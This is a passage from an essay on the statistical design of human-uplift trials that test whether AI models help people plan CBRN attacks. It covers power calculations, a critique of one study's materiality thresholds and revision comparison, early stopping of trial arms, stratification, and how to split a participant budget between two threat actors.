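|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | No | 69% |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | No | 19% |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | No | 26% |

These groups add up to 531, although the paper gives a total of 527.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is help with planning from scratch, which they measured by comparing group C's plans with the combined first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is help with improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans. The distinction is useful because some actors start with nothing while others already have a draft.

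To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale, such as one point on an 11-point scale. In each domain, at least one measure had to meet both conditions for both kinds of uplift. Only the radiological domain had such a measure. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its content filter. The paper reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest, but gives no scores or sample sizes for that retest.

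Combining the first-day plans of groups A and B was efficient because it gave the chemical comparison 92 control plans for 45 AI-assisted ones, enough to detect a difference of about 0.51 standard deviations before correcting for multiple comparisons. The correction raises that figure considerably because the graders scored several aspects of every stage of each plan. With 20 comparisons, for example, it would be about 0.70.

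The 10% minimum sensibly keeps a large trial from treating a trivial difference as material. Requiring both kinds of uplift is harder to defend in a safety test, because a real effect is easier to miss when it has to show up in two comparisons. A model could also help people a great deal with a first draft and very little with revisions, or the reverse, and not count as giving material uplift. In at least one domain in the study, the two kinds of uplift changed significantly in opposite directions. A "No" entry therefore means that a model didn't pass a demanding combined test, and the model could still give enough uplift to worry a regulator.

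A more basic flaw in the revision comparison is that no group revised without the model. Group A had the model on the second day, but it also had four more hours and the chance to reread its work after a break, so the study can't separate the model's effect from the others. If plans improved from 45 to 57 points with the model, and would have reached 53 with the extra time alone, the model would account for 4 of the 12 points.

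The team could have made the missing comparison by bringing group B back for four hours with a search engine, then subtracting its improvement from group A's. This would have added about 180 hours of participants' time per domain and required no new recruits. With 45 people in each group and a correlation of 0.6 between the two days' scores, the comparison could have detected a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations before correction.

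Requiring both kinds of uplift to pass gives some protection against this flaw, since extra time alone couldn't produce generative uplift on the first day. The radiological finding is therefore more secure than it would be if it rested on revision scores alone. The flaw matters more in the chemical domain, where the model seemed to improve the operational side of plans only when people were revising, because extra time could explain that result.

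It's also unclear whether people with the model could search the web, because the paper says that those without the model had a search engine "instead". If group C had no search engine, it was not matched with its control group, and the trial probably understated what the model would add for someone who could also search the web.

The percentages for expert-level work come only from people who used the model, so they aren't evidence of uplift. The same is true of another secondary measure, which compared experts' estimates of whether plans would succeed with a threshold, the historical success rate of similar plots. The chemical plans averaged 11% for delivery against a threshold of 55%, and the radiological plans averaged 23% against a threshold of 7%. The thresholds differ far more than the average estimates do, and the radiological threshold is based on only three successes in 42 recorded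 plots.

### Stopping arms early

A team testing several models can use a multi-stage trial, in which researchers analyse the results partway through and stop the least promising arms. With 120 people, two models and one internet control, a conventional trial would have 40 people in each arm and could detect uplift of 0.63 standard deviations. A two-stage trial could test 20 people in each arm, drop the weaker model and divide the remaining 60 people between the other model and the control. The final comparison would have 50 people in each arm and could detect uplift of roughly 0.56 standard deviations.

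The improvement is modest, and the early choice is unreliable. If the true difference in helpfulness between the two models were 5 points, the team would drop the more helpful one about one time in five.

Ordinary multi-stage trials also make budgeting hard. Greenstreet, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi‐Stage Drop‐the‐Loser Design With Superiority Boundaries* that these trials often need fewer people on average than a conventional multi-arm trial but more at most, and that funding usually depends on the maximum. A "drop-the-losers" design fixes the total in advance, so it suits a team that can recruit no more than 120 people. Wason, Stallard and colleagues (2016) extend this design to more than two stages in *A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials*.

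Early stopping also distorts the estimates. *A multi-arm multi-stage clinical trial design for binary outcomes*, which uses tuberculosis treatment as its example, calculates the average error for arms that reach the end. Under one strict rule, a treatment with no true effect passes the first analysis 20% of the time, and its estimated benefit in those cases averages about 4 percentage points. Arms that stop early have the opposite error, because researchers stop them when their early results are low. In a misuse trial, these are the arms whose models looked safest, so their low scores aren't good evidence of safety.

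The rule for stopping arms has to preserve the comparison that matters. *Bayesian adaptive designs for multi-arm trials* considers a rule for an orthopaedic trial that drops any treatment with less than a 10% probability of being the best, but never drops the control. An uplift trial with two matched pairs has two controls, and the rule has to keep both. If the team stops the literature control because its scores are low, they can no longer measure what AI adds for people with literature.

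### Getting more from the same people

Scoring subtasks separately gives each participant several chances to show an effect, but five scores from one person provide much less information than one score from each of five people. If the correlation between any two subtasks is 0.5, averaging five of them reduces the variance by 40%, so 120 people who each complete five subtasks provide as much information as 200 who each complete one. The two-arm trial could then detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on a single subtask's scale.

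Good scores on separate steps can hide a failure of the whole plan. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to judge each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded. This kept one early mistake from spoiling the rest of the data, but a plan with an impossible second step could still get high marks for its fifth. They sensibly asked for ratings of the whole plan as well. A team should choose one combined score as its main outcome, since testing every subtask separately makes a false positive more likely.

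Stratified assignment adds almost no work or expense. Researchers sort people by characteristics likely to affect their scores, then randomise within each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying by expertise and AI literacy, and using small balanced blocks when a trial has fewer than 500 people. If half the volunteers in a 120-person trial use chatbots every day, randomising without stratification would put at least 36 of those 60 people in the same arm about one time in 20. Stratifying also improves precision if the analysis accounts for the strata. If expertise explains a quarter of the variation in scores, the two-arm trial's smallest detectable effect falls from 0.51 to 0.44.

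Sorting participants into too many categories defeats the purpose because the groups become too small. Three levels of expertise, three of AI literacy and two recruitment sites make 18 groups, with fewer than seven people in each on average. Testing expertise beforehand can give participants practice or hints about the task, so a short questionnaire may be safer than a test that resembles the trial.

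Reusing an old control group gives up the protection of random assignment, though it appears to save the most participants. If a team already has results from 60 people who used the web, it could give all 120 new participants the AI system and detect an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But any difference between the old and new groups in recruitment, timing, grading or the web itself would become part of the measured uplift. In Anthropic's virology trials, for example, the controls appear to have done better with four days than with two, so reusing the earlier group would have exaggerated the later model's effect.

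Search engines increasingly include AI, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, so an internet-only group from two years ago may have had different resources from one today. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standard task libraries and version-controlled testing infrastructure among the solutions practitioners are developing. These would make trials more comparable, but they wouldn't make volunteers from different years equivalent.

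A cautious compromise is to recruit a smaller new control group and use the old one as a supplement. With 80 people in the AI arm and 40 new controls, the team could detect an effect of 0.54 standard deviations from the new participants alone. Adding the 60 old controls would lower this to 0.42. The team can test whether the two control groups differ, but would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations or more. As with the carryover test, failing to find a difference is weak grounds for combining the data. The comparison with the new controls alone should remain the main result.

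### One budget and two actors

Suppose a company has 120 participants and wants to model two threat actors. The first is a novice working alone with the web. The second is a team of three specialists with the web, paid journals and textbooks. Ideally, the company would run five arms: novices working from memory, novices with the web, novices with the web and AI, specialist teams with literature, and specialist teams with literature and AI.

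The company should cut the closed-book arm first, because it doesn't represent either actor and a small pilot can provide some of the same information. The remaining arms form two matched pairs, and the company should keep or drop each pair as a whole.

The next table assumes that teams' scores vary as much as individuals' scores, and counts each team as one observation.

| How the company uses 120 people | Smallest detectable uplift for novices | Smallest detectable uplift for teams |
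|---|---|---|
| 120 novices, 60 in each arm | 10 points | Not measured |
| 40 teams of three, 20 in each arm | Not measured | 18 points |
| 60 novices, 30 in each arm, and 20 teams, 10 in each arm | 14 points | 25 points |
| 60 novices, 30 in each arm, and 20 teams in a crossover | 14 points | 11 points |

If AI adds 15 points for the novices and 11 for the teams, the third option has an 83% chance of detecting the novices' gain but only a 23% chance of detecting the teams', so half the budget goes to a comparison that will probably be inconclusive. The crossover raises the chance of detecting the teams' gain to about 79%, if the correlation between their two scores is 0.6 and carryover is the same in both orders, but it doubles the specialists' time. If the company can run only one session per team on average, it could run a crossover with ten teams, which would have about a 49% chance of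 detecting the teams' gain.

The fourth option seems best if the company can write two comparable tasks for the teams and pay them to return. Otherwise it should choose the actor its decision depends on and drop the other pair. For a chatbot that anyone can use, that will often mean keeping the novices and making no claim about organised groups. If the company plans to offer the model only to laboratories and universities, it should keep the specialist pair. A company that keeps only the novices has enough people to restore the closed-book arm, using the 20, 50 and 50 split.

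The two pairs should be separate two-arm trials, even if the company runs them in the same month. Novices with the web and specialists with journals can't share a control group, so a single trial wouldn't need fewer participants. Both groups would also have to do the same task by the same deadline, which might be too hard for the novices or too easy for the specialists.

Running the trials separately also lets the company learn from the first before paying for the second. If the novices' uplift is well above the company's limit, the model needs stronger safeguards regardless of how the specialists would perform, and the company can save the specialists' time for testing the revised version.

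A single four-arm trial is the better choice if the two actors differ only in their access to literature. The company could recruit 120 people with the same training, have them all work alone, and randomly assign both the literature and the AI. It could detect an average AI effect of about 10 points and also measure how much the literature itself helped. With novices and specialist teams, any difference between the two uplift figures could come from skill, teamwork or access to literature, and the company couldn't tell which by adding more participants of the same two kinds.
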